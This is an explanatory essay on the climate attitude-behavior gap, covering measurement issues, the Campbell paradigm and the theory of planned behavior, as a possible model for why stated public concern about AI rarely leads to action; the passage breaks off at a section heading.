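# The climate attitude-behavior gap as a model for dormant concern about AI

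## What the attitude-behavior gap is, and why it is compared with concern about AI

The attitude-behavior gap is the difference between how people's attitudes suggest they will act and what they do. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1930s, at first in cases such as racial prejudice and cheating in the classroom. Environmental researchers took it up later and often call it the value-action gap, and climate change is now a standard case. Steg (2023), in *Psychology of Climate Change*, reports that people across the world generally believe the climate is changing, humans are the cause and the consequences are bad. Concern has also been growing, but people do not persistently act on it. Artificial intelligence may be a similar case, since many people call it worrying when a pollster asks but hardly any bring it up themselves.

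### The terms

An attitude is a person's favorable or unfavorable evaluation of an object or an action. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attitudes toward general targets, such as a park, an ethnic group or a policy, from attitudes toward particular actions involving them. The two can conflict, as when someone loves Yosemite National Park but dreads driving there in August.

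Behavior is what a person does, such as taking the bus to work. An intention is the decision to do it, made beforehand. Stated concern is the worry about a risk that a person reports when asked, as in a poll on climate or AI. A patient who answers "yes, quite worried" when her doctor asks about her heart has stated a concern, whether or not she had thought about her heart that week.

An issue's salience is how readily it comes to mind and how much it weighs against other issues, which is different from how worrying people find it. A homeowner may find the state of his roof very worrying when somebody mentions it, then forget it until the next storm. *Mind the Gap* (Kollmuss and Agyeman, 2002) describes survey evidence of this difference from Diekmann and Franzen. People in poorer countries put the environment low when they rank the most pressing problems, but they rate it as a severe problem,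 as people in rich countries also do. Ranking forces people to choose between problems and rating does not, so two polls can accurately report opposite results.

With these terms in hand, three kinds of inaction that look alike from the outside come apart:

- **The attitude-behavior gap.** A man thinks highly of exercise and takes the elevator every day. He has never planned to do otherwise.
- **The intention-behavior gap.** A woman decides to go to the gym on Tuesday, packs her bag, and on Tuesday goes home instead. This is the part of the attitude-behavior gap that lies between deciding to act and acting.
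- **Ignorance.** A family sleeps above a cellar full of radon, a radioactive gas, and has never heard of radon. The family has no attitude toward the problem for its behavior to contradict, so there is no gap.

The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. A leaflet could save the family, but the man already knows what would be in a leaflet on exercise. The woman needs something that gets her to the gym on Tuesday evening.

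### From LaPiere's hotels to Wicker's review

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled across the United States with a young Chinese couple and noted how hotels and restaurants received them. Prejudice against Asians was common, so he expected refusals. Only one of the 251 establishments they visited turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the same places to ask whether they would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests." Of the 128 that answered, 118 said no. He published the comparison in 1934.

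Later writers have often taken this as proof that attitudes and behavior have little to do with each other. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, call that a misreading. They argue that LaPiere was criticizing the questionnaire, and the assumption that what it records will lead to actual behavior in a specific situation. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes a complaint by LaPiere that supports their reading, that social attitudes are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation." A hotel keeper answering a letter about an imaginary guest is in a different situation from one with two tired travelers at the desk. The same complaint applies to polls about distant risks, because a poll answer is also a verbal response to a symbolic situation.

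The study is also weaker than its fame suggests. Ajzen and colleagues recount Dillehay's 1973 objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. They add that the letter measured intention, because it asked what the establishment would do. So if the founding study of the attitude-behavior gap shows a gap at all, it is between intention and behavior. A 2012 replication by Howerton, Meltzer and Olson found much the same pattern with bed and breakfasts. Emails about a honeymoon booking were refused or ignored more often when they seemed to come from a man in a same-gender relationship, while every establishment the researchers telephoned accepted the booking, whatever the caller's apparent orientation. But the researchers telephoned different establishments from the ones they emailed, so this study also compares two ways of asking and cannot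 show that any one owner said one thing and did another.

In a 1937 study, Stephen Corey measured college students' attitudes toward cheating at the start of a semester and then let the same students score their own tests. Their attitudes had almost no correlation with their cheating.

In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed at least 45 studies that compared people's stated attitudes with their observed behavior, such as job satisfaction with absenteeism, or opinions of labor unions with attendance at union meetings. He wrote that the correlations were "rarely above .30" and often "near zero." A correlation of 0 means that attitudes don't help predict behavior, at least in a linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they predict it perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in behavior that attitudes account for, so a correlation of .30 corresponds to about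 9 percent. Wicker also doubted that people have stable attitudes at all.

That last step went too far. Herbert Kelman objected in 1974 that Wicker had concentrated on experiments and neglected survey data, where the link was much stronger. Another review, *Attitudes and behavior*, concluded that most studies find a positive relationship, large enough to suggest that attitudes help cause behavior but too small for measuring attitudes to replace measuring behavior. Ajzen and colleagues now blame much of the early failure on researchers who measured a broad attitude and then tried to predict a single act from it.

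Researchers also found that even broad attitudes predict single acts fairly well under some conditions, such as when people have a personal stake. Sivacek and Crano, in a 1982 study that Ajzen and colleagues describe, asked college students about a proposed comprehensive exam that they would have to pass to graduate, then gave them the chance to sign a petition against it, volunteer for the campaign and pledge hours of work. Attitudes correlated with these acts at .24 to .42 among the third of students with the least at stake, and at .60 to .74 among the third with the most. Direct experience has a similar effect. In an experiment by Regan and Fazio, students' stated interest in several types of puzzle correlated with their later choices among them at .51 and .54 if they had tried the puzzles, and at .22 and .20 if they had only seen solved examples. Exams and puzzles are very different from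 planetary risks, but most people know the worst that climate change or AI might do only at second hand. If these findings carry over, their attitudes probably predict their actions poorly.

### The value-action gap and the failure of information

According to Kollmuss and Agyeman, environmental researchers in the early 1970s used linear models in which knowledge of the environment produces concern, and concern produces behavior that protects it. Critics later called these "deficit" models because they attribute inaction to a lack of information. Governments acted on the idea anyway. Britain ran an energy-saving campaign called "Save It" in the mid-1970s and another, "Are You Doing Your Bit?", from 1998.

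Kollmuss and Agyeman write that, in most cases, more knowledge and awareness did not lead to more protective behavior. In one of their examples, a survey of Americans by Willett Kempton and colleagues, strong environmentalists and people the researchers took to be strong opponents knew equally little about environmental issues, so knowledge can hardly explain the difference between them. People can also change their behavior without being concerned. After Massachusetts put a deposit on bottles, people there recycled over 80 percent of them, while Boston's overall recycling rate was below 10 percent.

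The attitude-behavior gap is also called the value-action gap, a name James Blake gave it in a 1999 article on British environmental policy that drew on a local sustainability project in Huntingdonshire, England. Blake described three kinds of barrier between concern and action. Barriers of individuality are a person's temperament and other attitudes that outweigh the environmental one. Barriers of responsibility arise when people feel that they can't influence the problem or shouldn't have to. In the community Blake studied, distrust of local and national government contributed to this feeling. Barriers of practicality, such as a lack of time or money, stop people from acting whatever their attitudes. Blake included lack of information as only one of several practical barriers.

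Blake thought that individual barriers matter most for people who care little about the environment. Kollmuss and Agyeman disagree, citing their yearly flights from the United States to Europe to see their families, which go against their convictions about air travel and global warming. They also fault Blake for leaving out family pressure and cultural norms.

Kollmuss and Agyeman grant that people need a basic grasp of a problem, and of which behaviors cause it, before they can act on it deliberately, but they deny that more knowledge is enough on its own. Their review is narrative and reports a number of findings at second hand, so it gives no good estimate of how much each factor matters, and they conclude that no single diagram could include all the factors and stay useful. But later findings on information are similar. Steg notes that efforts to strengthen people's perceptions of climate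 change have had rather weak effects, perhaps because most people already believe in it. *The Belief–Action Gap in Environmental Psychology* (2022) attributes the gap to a mixture of measurement problems, poor information about the exact impact of one's actions, structural obstacles and psychological factors. It concludes that we should expect such a gap and need not explain it by human irrationality.

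### Private and political action

So far "action" has covered everything from sorting bottles to signing petitions. These actions can be private or political, and a person can do a lot of one kind and none of the other. Private action is a change in one's own consumption or household, such as driving less. Political action is an attempt to change what governments, companies or other people do, such as voting on an issue, writing to a representative or protesting.

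The distinction comes largely from Stern's *Toward a Coherent Theory of Environmentally Significant Behavior* (2000), which has finer categories. Stern separates private-sphere behavior, committed activism, milder public acts such as petitioning or joining an organization, and support for public policies. He counts policy support as behavior, though telling an interviewer that one approves of a regulation is closer to an attitude than to an action. He also sets apart what people do inside organizations, such as an engineer designing a more or less polluting product.

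The two kinds of action reduce emissions in different ways. Using less heating oil cuts them directly, but by a tiny amount, and it matters only when many people independently do the same. A petition reduces emissions only if it helps to change a policy, which then changes the behavior of many people and organizations at once. Good intentions don't guarantee that either kind of action will work. Stern mentions that two decades after ozone-destroying substances were banned from spray cans, many Americans avoided the cans to protect the ozone layer.

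Survey data also support Stern's division. He and his colleagues used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, on the environmental questions in the 1993 General Social Survey, a large American survey. Household behaviors such as buying organic produce formed one cluster, signing petitions and belonging to an environmental group formed another, and willingness to make financial sacrifices formed a third. A 1994 survey gave similar clusters, each associated with its own pattern of values and beliefs. Taking part in demonstrations didn't fit any of the clusters, and none of the theories they tested predicted it well. The data are self-reported, and the result for demonstrations rests on a single question. Even so, it would be rash to assume that what gets people to recycle will also get them to protest.

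This matters a great deal for AI, because most of what a worried person could do about it is political rather than private. A household can burn less fuel, but it does not train advanced AI models, and giving up a chatbot is only loosely comparable to giving up a car.

### Dormant concern and the climate comparison

Dormant concern is stated concern with low salience and little action. Each of these three parts needs to be checked separately, since a poll showing that people are worried establishes only the first. The word "dormant" also implies that the concern could become active later. But some people who say they are worried might only be giving a polite answer to a question they had never considered and will not consider again. Others might already think about the issue often but see nothing useful to do.

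Climate change is the usual comparison for AI because it too is a large, slow, collective risk that many people acknowledge but few act on. Kollmuss and Agyeman give reasons why such risks fail to move people. People can't see greenhouse gases accumulate, so they learn about the danger from graphs and secondhand reports, which inform them without engaging their emotions. The change is also gradual, and people notice sudden changes far more easily. Most people can't follow the complex systems involved, so they can easily underestimate the problem. Much of this seems to apply to AI, although AI may not be a slow risk. Climate change is also a useful comparison because researchers have spent decades measuring its attitude-behavior gap and trying to narrow it, while no comparable body of work exists on AI.

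It is not yet known whether the research on climate applies to AI. If people worry about AI but seldom think of it and do little about it, their reasons may be the same as for climate or different. The methods that got people to act on climate also may or may not work for AI, where nearly all the action is political.

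## How much of the climate gap is real and how much is measurement

Researchers find an attitude-behavior gap by measuring an attitude and a behavior and comparing the two, so a gap can come from a bad measurement or a bad comparison as well as from a real mismatch between what people think and what they do. Suppose a survey finds that 80 percent of people worry about climate change and 10 percent live without a car (both figures are invented). The difference would not by itself show that people fail to act on their worry, because worrying about the climate is different from disliking cars, and telling a pollster you are worried is much easier than selling a car.

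### Matching the attitude to the act

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977) that attitudes predict behavior well when researchers measure both at the same level of detail, which psychologists now call the compatibility principle. They described any act by four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. Answers to "Would you like taking the bus to work this winter?", which specifies all four, should predict who takes the bus that winter much better than answers to "Do you care about the environment?", which specifies only a target.

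Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed in a 1979 study of contraception that the size of the gap depends on how specific the attitude question is. They measured women's attitudes and found out two years later who had used the pill. The correlation with pill use was .08 for attitudes toward birth control in general, .32 for attitudes toward birth control pills, .53 for attitudes toward using them, and .57 for attitudes toward using them during the next two years. The women and their behavior were the same in all four comparisons, but a researcher who had asked only the general question would have reported a very large gap.

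Studies of green behavior often ask about general environmental attitudes rather than attitudes toward the specific behavior. Taube, Kibbe and colleagues, in *Applying the Campbell Paradigm to Sustainable Travel Behavior*, mention repeated findings that general environmental attitudes explain rather little about specific travel choices. The compatibility principle would predict this, since a person can care about the environment and still hate taking the bus.

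Researchers can also correct the mismatch between a broad attitude and a single act by measuring many acts. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, describe a long-standing rule in attitude research that single questions should be compared with single acts, and broad scales with broad scales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an environmental attitude correlates at .20 with each of 20 green acts, and that the acts correlate at .10 with one another. The attitude then correlates at about .53 with the total score for all 20 acts. This correlation is higher because accidents that affect a single act, such as a broken bicycle, partly cancel out in the total.

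The compatibility principle improves prediction, but it doesn't solve the original puzzle. A person's attitude toward taking the bus this winter already takes account of the cold, the wait and the fare. Even if that attitude predicts bus travel well, we learn little about whether concern for the climate leads people to take the bus. The gap is now between people's general attitude toward the climate and their attitude toward the specific act.

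### What people report doing

Many studies of green behavior ask people what they did instead of observing it. NAAEE's *The Validity of Self-Report Measures of Pro-Environmental Behavior*, a summary for environmental educators, notes that evaluations of environmental education commonly rely on such self-reports. It summarizes a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in which Christine Kormos and Robert Gifford compared self-reports with objective measures of the same behavior. The two correlated at .46, which is strong by the standards of psychology. Squaring that figure, however, shows that self-reports account for only about 21 percent of the variation in measured behavior.

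Such errors can make a gap look larger than it is. For example, an attitude might truly correlate with behavior at .50 (an invented figure), while a study's self-reports correlate with actual behavior at .46, the average Kormos and Gifford found. If the errors in the self-reports are unrelated to the attitude, the study will find a correlation of .50 × .46, or .23, which is less than half the true correlation.

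Errors in self-reports are often related to the attitude being studied. People like to look good, and a person who cares about the environment has more reason to exaggerate her recycling, which makes attitudes and behavior look closer than they are. Exaggerated concern makes the gap look wider. The Hot or Cool Institute's *Attitude-Behavior Gap* describes environmental concern as a trendy "must-feel", which leads people to overstate how much it matters in their decisions. Because self-reports can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is, no single correction will work for every study.

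More recently, Koller, Pankowska and Brick (2023) warned in *Identifying bias in self-reported pro-environmental behavior* that self-reports often contain enough measurement error to bias estimates and lead to incorrect findings. *Measuring Pro-Environmental Behavior* (2019) reviews alternatives such as informant reports, trained observers, technical devices and laboratory tasks. However, Deltomme, Gorissen and Weijters point out that it is unclear whether these alternatives agree with one another, as they should if they all measure the same thing.

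### Green acts and low emissions

Even a perfect record of someone's green acts can be a poor measure of their emissions. A typical questionnaire lists behaviors and counts how many a person performs. Someone who recycles, buys organic food, carries a cloth bag and flies to Thailand every winter can therefore score higher than someone who dislikes environmentalists but lives in a small apartment and has never owned a car.

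Pro-environmental attitudes seem to predict some behaviors better than others. Ian Alcock and colleagues found in 2017 that these attitudes went together with green behavior in the household but not with less discretionary air travel. *The Belief–Action Gap in Environmental Psychology* cites their study as evidence, along with a 2019 study by Adrian Camilleri and colleagues, who found that consumers underestimate the emissions from food. A shopper who underestimates the emissions from beef may act entirely in line with her concern and still emit a great deal. Her emissions would then reflect bad information rather than a failure to act on her beliefs.

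The gap between people's concern about the climate and what they do because of it is different from the gap between their concern and the carbon they emit. A campaign that got everyone to recycle could close the first gap and barely change the second. Most of the psychological research measures the first, although only the second matters for the climate.

### The Campbell paradigm

In *Reviving Campbell's Paradigm for Attitude Research* (2010), Florian Kaiser, Katarzyna Byrka and Terry Hartig argue that much of what looks like inconsistency comes from comparing easy acts with hard ones. They draw on the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1963 proposal that researchers infer the strength of an attitude from the difficulties a person will overcome for it. Telling a pollster that you worry about the climate is very easy. Recycling paper is also easy, cycling to work is harder, and living without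 a car is harder still. On this view, a person's attitude is stronger the more of the hard things they do, and weak if they do only the easy ones.

Refusing guests in person takes more nerve than refusing them by letter, so a moderately prejudiced hotel keeper in LaPiere's study would refuse the couple only by letter. Only a hotel keeper who refused them in person and then welcomed them by letter would be inconsistent.

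Campbell originally used a strict model, the Guttman scale, in which anyone who performs a hard act also performs every easier one. Real people are less orderly than that. Kaiser and his colleagues replaced it with the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had developed for tests of ability and which deals in probabilities. In its simplest form,

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − d)))

where P is the probability that a person performs an act, a is the strength of the person's attitude and d is the difficulty of the act. When a equals d, the probability is one half. Each additional unit of attitude multiplies the odds of acting by about 2.7, and each additional unit of difficulty divides them by the same number.

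An example shows how this produces a gap. Everyone in a town has the same environmental attitude, a = 1. The difficulty of recycling paper is −1, of cycling to work 1, and of living without a car 4. The numbers are invented, but the order of difficulty follows Kaiser and Wilson.

| Act | Difficulty (d) | Probability with a = 1 | If a rises by 1 | If d falls by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling paper | −1 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
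| Cycling to work | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Living without a car | 4 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

In the town, 88 percent of people recycle and only 5 percent live without a car, because living without a car is harder. Nobody is inconsistent, since every resident has the same attitude whether they are sorting paper or thinking about a car. A visitor who saw these percentages might wrongly conclude that most people there don't mean what they say.

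The last two columns compare a campaign with a change in circumstances. Strengthening everyone's attitude by one unit raises the share living without a car from 5 to 12 percent. Making it two units easier to live without a car, perhaps with better trains, raises the share to 27 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the second change is twice as large. Only the difference between a and d matters in the formula, so raising a by one unit has the same effect as lowering d by one. The case for making things easier therefore depends on how hard each is to change in practice. Steg reported weak results from efforts to strengthen people's perceptions of climate change, which suggests that attitudes are often the harder of the two to change.

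### Is the Campbell paradigm circular?

If researchers infer an attitude from what people do, they can't reasonably then use it to explain their behavior. Campbell himself worried about this. Kaiser and Wilson reply that researchers can measure the attitude with one set of responses and test it against a separate behavior. They tried this on a survey from the 1984 American presidential election, in which 2,257 people gave 44 reactions to Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Guessing that everyone voted for Reagan would have been right for 58 percent of the voters in the sample. Predicting votes from people's reactions to the candidates was right for 87 percent.

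The election test rebuts the charge of circularity, but it is an easy test of everything else. Attitudes toward two candidates concern almost exactly the same thing as a vote between them, so the compatibility principle also implies that the attitudes should predict the vote well. Voting for Reagan is not noticeably harder than voting for Mondale. Kaiser and Wilson present the test as an illustration, for which they had no theory of which reactions should be harder than others.

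*How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?* (Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel) uses a 2001 survey of 787 people in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. They answered 50 questions about their past behavior and 48 about their opinions, intentions and sense of what others expected. After a correction for measurement error, the two sets of answers correlated at .83. If that figure is right, opinions and reported acts are largely two ways to measure the same thing, and there is hardly any gap between them. But respondents gave both sets of answers on the same questionnaire, so a wish to look good or consistent could have inflated the correlation. Also, only 16 percent of the people selected for the survey returned a completed form.

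The concept of difficulty is a bigger problem. Taube and colleagues explain that the Campbell paradigm measures how hard an act is by how many people perform it in a given setting. The Hot or Cool Institute mentions a "30:3" pattern, in which 30 percent of consumers intend to buy ethical goods and 3 percent do. In the formula, buying comes out about 2.6 units harder than intending to buy. That is a fair description, but the difference could come from high prices, empty shelves, forgetfulness or false answers to the interviewer, and the paradigm puts all of these into d. It can show that a gap doesn't require inconsistent people, but not why a particular act is hard.

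It can still fail a test, because it requires the behaviors to rank in about the same order of difficulty for everyone in a given setting. If half of a town found cycling harder than living without a car and the other half found the reverse, one scale couldn't describe them all.

The paradigm also gives a reason to be careful with polls. Kaiser's group at Otto von Guericke University in Magdeburg warns that "undemanding opinions must not be confused with behavior-relevant attitudes." Answering a poll on climate or AI demands very little. If most people give a worried answer and few do anything more, the simplest explanation is that they are a little worried.

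### Do attitudes matter less when acting is expensive?

The Campbell paradigm treats attitude and difficulty as additive, so a stronger attitude improves the odds of cycling to work and the odds of living without a car by the same factor. In *Green and Greenback*, Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003) instead proposed the low-cost hypothesis. It holds that environmental concern influences behavior mainly where acting is inexpensive and convenient, and that its influence shrinks as expense and inconvenience grow. They counted recycling and shopping choices among the low-cost behaviors, and found support for the hypothesis in a random sample of 2,307 Germans.

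The two views disagree about how much weight, b, to give a in the formula. In the Campbell paradigm, b is always 1. On the low-cost hypothesis, b gets smaller as d gets larger. If b has fallen to 0.2 (another invented number) by the time an act is as hard as living without a car, raising a from 1 to 2 lifts the share of people without cars from 2.2 to 2.7 percent, instead of from 5 to 12 percent when b is 1. If the low-cost hypothesis is right, persuading people to care more does almost nothing to get them to take the hardest actions.

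Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo tested the hypothesis with real money in *Experimental evidence of an environmental attitude-behavior gap in high-cost situations* (2019). According to Linnaeus University, where two of them worked, they gave American participants a sum they could keep or invest in preventing carbon dioxide emissions, at a substantial risk of losing what they invested. Participants generally invested when the stakes were low but not when they were high, and their environmental attitudes affected what they did only when the stakes were low.

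Taube and colleagues, who include Kaiser, found the opposite in three studies of travel:

- They asked 529 drivers how often they turned off their engines at red lights and railroad crossings, and compared cars that had an automatic stop/start system with cars that didn't.
- They approached 382 employees of two German research institutes as they arrived at work and gave them questionnaires, which carried a hidden mark to record whether each person had come by car.
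- They had 176 people choose routes in an online navigation task. Slower routes saved carbon dioxide and earned a real donation, but people who chose them had to sit through longer videos. Half saw the greenest route first and half saw the fastest.

Stronger attitudes and easier conditions were both associated with greener travel. Among the commuters, each additional unit of attitude multiplied the odds of arriving without a car by about 1.6, while having a car in the household divided them by about 17. Some of those households presumably bought a car because they meant to drive to work, so the car itself may not explain the whole difference. In the navigation task, showing the greenest route first saved about as much carbon dioxide as a 1.3-unit increase in attitude. The pooled interaction, which measures how much the effect of attitude depends on the conditions, was .04. Taube and colleagues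 called this "virtually zero", and researchers conventionally call .10 small.

That conclusion is a bit too strong. Among the commuters, the effect of attitude did weaken as the trip got longer, as Diekmann and Preisendörfer would expect, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07). Taken at face value, it implies that attitude would have no effect for someone who lives roughly 20 to 30 kilometers farther from work than average. Before pooling, Taube and colleagues averaged this result with two others, including one for season, which had made no detectable difference to how people traveled. Including season makes a small interaction more likely. The navigation study was also too small to rule out a sizable interaction on its own.

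Other studies don't settle the matter either. Taube and colleagues cite two German studies of travel. Marcel Hunecke and colleagues found no interaction, while Christian Klöckner and Anke Blöbaum found one between car access and people's intentions. *The impact of attitudes and behavioral costs on environmental behavior*, which reports a natural experiment on household recycling, notes that the effects of attitudes are generally rather small and vary considerably between studies, and it is hard to tell whether an already small effect gets smaller.

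Part of the dispute may come from how researchers measure the effect of attitudes. In the table above, one more unit of attitude adds 7 percentage points to recycling, 23 to cycling and 7 to living without a car, although it multiplies the odds by the same factor each time. A researcher who compared only recycling with cycling would conclude that attitudes matter more when the behavior is harder, while one who compared only cycling with living without a car would conclude the opposite. Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, list both patterns among those proposed in the literature, along with a third in which the effect of attitudes rises and then falls as behaviors get harder. The Campbell paradigm predicts this third pattern even though it gives attitudes the same weight for every behavior.

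Easy acts therefore provide the best test between the two views. The low-cost hypothesis predicts that attitudes matter most for these acts, while the Campbell paradigm predicts that they make little difference in percentage points, because nearly everyone performs the easiest acts anyway. For everyday choices, the three travel studies make the Campbell paradigm's additive view more plausible. The low-cost hypothesis could still be right for very demanding acts, since stop/start systems and one-minute videos are weak evidence of what people will do when an act costs as much as a car. Either way, few people will perform such acts until they get easier.

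### People who do more than they believe

Some people do more for the climate than their stated beliefs would suggest. *Bridging the Green Gap*, written by the researchers who ran the study, describes data from more than 51,000 people in 60 countries, collected in an experiment on climate messages. Liberals believed in climate change more strongly than conservatives did and were more supportive of climate policy. Participants could also spend time and effort on a task that generated donations for planting trees. Among the 4,302 people who had seen no message, liberals and conservatives contributed about equally through this task.

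The researchers think this is due more to conservatives acting despite their beliefs than to liberals failing to act on theirs. They suggest conservatives may plant trees to preserve natural beauty, or to help the environment without endorsing more government. They also cite Debra Davidson and colleagues' 2019 study of farmers who doubted climate change but adopted practices that reduce it. Zíka, Olšová and Jánská likewise concluded in 2025 that "some do more for the environment than they believe."

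It is harder to say that anyone's action *exceeds* their belief, because belief in climate change and effort in a tree-planting task have no common unit. The data show that the groups differ in belief but not in effort, but they don't show which group's effort fails to match its belief. Tree planting is also a single act with unusually broad appeal. Because the sample comes from 60 countries, the result doesn't establish how strong the pattern is among conservatives in the United States, where one might most expect it.

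Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that belief and action are two signs of one attitude, because the liberals should then have planted more trees. One explanation is that agreeing with a statement about climate change is harder for some people than for others. Kaiser and Wilson count breaking social norms as a behavioral cost, and a conservative whose friends all scoff at climate change faces that cost when he says he believes in it, but not when he plants a tree. In that case the order of difficulty differs between liberals and conservatives, and his survey answer understates how much he cares about the environment.

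### Is the remaining gap irrational?

Poor measurement explains much of the weak correlation between attitudes and actions. In Davidson and Jaccard's study, better questions raised the correlation from .08 to .57, although even .57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in what the women did. But better questionnaires won't close the gap between the number of people who worry about the climate and the number who live without a car, because people actually have those cars.

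The money, time and effort that acting requires can explain most of that difference without assuming that anyone is irrational. A person may sincerely want a stable climate but want a short commute more. *The Belief–Action Gap in Environmental Psychology* reaches a similar conclusion, which seems right but incomplete. People can also misjudge what acting requires. They may think the bus is slower than it is, or overestimate how hard an act would be for them (psychologists call this low perceived behavioral control). They may also rationalize the conflict between their attitudes and their behavior. Diekmann and Preisendörfer (1998), in *Environmental Behavior*, found considerable inconsistencies between the two in Switzerland and Germany, and identified three mental strategies that people use to reconcile them. Someone who convinces herself that her recycling makes up for her flights is mistaken,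 even if the flights were worth it to her.

The gap is most plausibly irrational in people who have weighed the costs and decided to act, but then don't. Langenbach, Berger and colleagues found in *Cognitive Resources Moderate the Relationship Between Pro-Environmental Attitudes and Green Behavior* that whether green attitudes turn into green behavior depends partly on people's cognitive resources. For example, a tired commuter who meant to take the bus might drive out of habit.

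## The theory of planned behavior: from attitude to intention to act

A tired commuter who means to take the bus and then drives is still further along than many people who worry about the climate, because she has decided on a specific act. The theory of planned behavior is the best-known account of how people reach such decisions. In *Theory of planned behavior* (Ajzen, 1991), the central factor is the intention to perform a particular act, which indicates how hard a person is willing to try. The theory extends the theory of reasoned action, which Ajzen developed with Fishbein and which suits acts that people can perform whenever they choose. Ajzen added perceived behavioral control, a person's belief about how easy or hard an act is for them, to cover the many acts that people can't simply choose to perform.

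### From beliefs to an intention

In Ajzen's theory an intention depends on the person's attitude toward the act (A), on the subjective norm (SN), which is her belief that people who matter to her expect the act, and on her perceived behavioral control (PBC). Each of these rests on more specific beliefs, and each belief has a weight:

A ∝ Σ (b × e)

SN ∝ Σ (n × m)

PBC ∝ Σ (c × p)

Σ means "add up" and ∝ means "is proportional to". For the attitude, b is how likely the person thinks an outcome of the act is, and e is how good or bad she would find it. For the subjective norm, n is how strongly she believes a particular person or group wants her to act, and m is how much she wants to comply with them. For control, c is how often she expects to meet something that helps or hinders the act, and p is how much it would help or hinder.

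In an invented example, a woman is deciding whether to switch to a green electricity tariff. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that switching would cut emissions, which she values at +3, a 0.6 chance that it would cost more, which she values at −2, and a 0.5 chance that it would involve a tedious phone call, which she values at −1. Her attitude score is 2.4 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is barely favorable. Convincing her that the tariff is certain to cut emissions would raise the score to 1.3. Convincing her instead that there is only a 0.1 chance of a higher bill, which has nothing to do with the climate, would raise it to 1.7.

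Only the beliefs that come to mind at the time enter the sum. If a woman worries a great deal about the climate but doesn't think of it while she compares tariffs, her attitude will be based on the bill and the phone call. This is one way a sincere concern can have no effect when its salience is low.

The sums only roughly describe how people form attitudes. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, pooled the studies that had measured both specific beliefs and overall ratings. The sums correlated with the overall ratings at .50 for both attitude and the subjective norm and .52 for control, so they account for only about a quarter of the differences in people's overall ratings. Either the questionnaires miss many of the beliefs that matter, or people don't form their overall ratings by doing anything much like this arithmetic.

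The three parts then combine into an intention (I):

I = w₁A + w₂SN + w₃PBC

Researchers estimate the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ from many people's answers, and Ajzen expected them to differ between behaviors and situations. Concern about the climate has no term in the equation. It can make a person value a cut in emissions more, or lead her to spend time with people who expect her to act, but it won't change her intention unless it changes some of her beliefs about the act itself.

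### Why control enters twice

Control affects intentions because people seldom plan to do what they think they can't. In Ajzen's theory it also affects behavior directly:

B = v₁I + v₂PBC

where B is behavior and v₁ and v₂ are again weights that researchers estimate. One reason for the direct path is effort. If two people are equally determined to insulate their attics, the one who feels sure she can do it will probably keep going longer when the first roll of insulation doesn't fit. The other reason is that perceived control can stand in for actual control. Someone who believes that she can't insulate her attic may simply be right, perhaps because her landlord won't allow it.

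The second reason depends on people judging their control accurately, and Armitage and Conner doubt that they usually do. They quote Ajzen telling them, "When PBC is inaccurate all kinds of possibilities open up." For example, a tenant who doesn't know about the landlord's rule will form a firm intention but be unable to carry it out, and an owner who wrongly expects months of paperwork will never form the intention.

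When an act is entirely within a person's power, such as signing a petition already in front of her, intention should predict whether she does it, and perceived control should not improve the prediction.

### A green tariff and a missing railway

An example in which only control differs shows why the theory includes it. Suppose a man likes the idea of switching to a green tariff as much as the idea of commuting by rail, and his family would be equally pleased by either. He can change his tariff online in ten minutes, but his town has no railway line. The numbers in the table are invented. Scores run from 0 to 10, and the weights are 0.4 for attitude, 0.2 for the subjective norm and 0.4 for control.

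| | Green tariff | Commuting by rail, no line |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 8 | 8 |
| Subjective norm | 6 | 6 |
| Perceived behavioral control | 9 | 0 |
| Intention, by Ajzen's equation | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Intention, if control multiplies the rest | 6.6 | 0 |

The equation correctly gives him a much weaker intention to commute by rail, but the intention is still 4.4, even though there is no train for him to take. A lukewarm man who lives beside a station, with an attitude of 2, a norm of 2 and control of 8, also gets 4.4, and he might take the train now and then.

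But the equation adds control to the other two terms, so a strong attitude can make up for having no control at all. The last row of the table instead takes the average of attitude and norm, with attitude again counting double, and multiplies it by control, so zero control gives zero intention. *A Meta-Analytical Test of Perceived Behavioral Control Interactions* (Boudewyns, 2013) tested a similar idea, that attitudes and norms explain intentions less well when people feel they have little control.

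Earlier versions of Ajzen's theory also multiplied intention by control, so that control determined how much of an intention became behavior. Ajzen stopped emphasizing this interaction in 1991 because only one study in his review had found it, and only marginally. He suggested that adding the variables fits psychological data well even when they actually multiply. Armitage and Conner later found 19 studies that had tested the interaction properly, nine of which detected it. *Moderation Effects in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, a meta-analysis of health behaviors, also supports it, although the effect varied a lot between studies for reasons the analysis couldn't explain.

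The weights reflect what distinguishes the people in a sample from one another, so an obstacle that everybody shares hardly affects the weights. A survey in the man's town, for example, would find that nobody commutes by rail and that everybody knows why. Since control would be the same for everyone, it couldn't explain any difference between residents, and the researchers couldn't estimate its weight. They might even conclude that control doesn't matter there, although it is the only factor that does. People who would like a say in how companies build AI may also share an obstacle of this kind.

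### How well the theory predicts behavior

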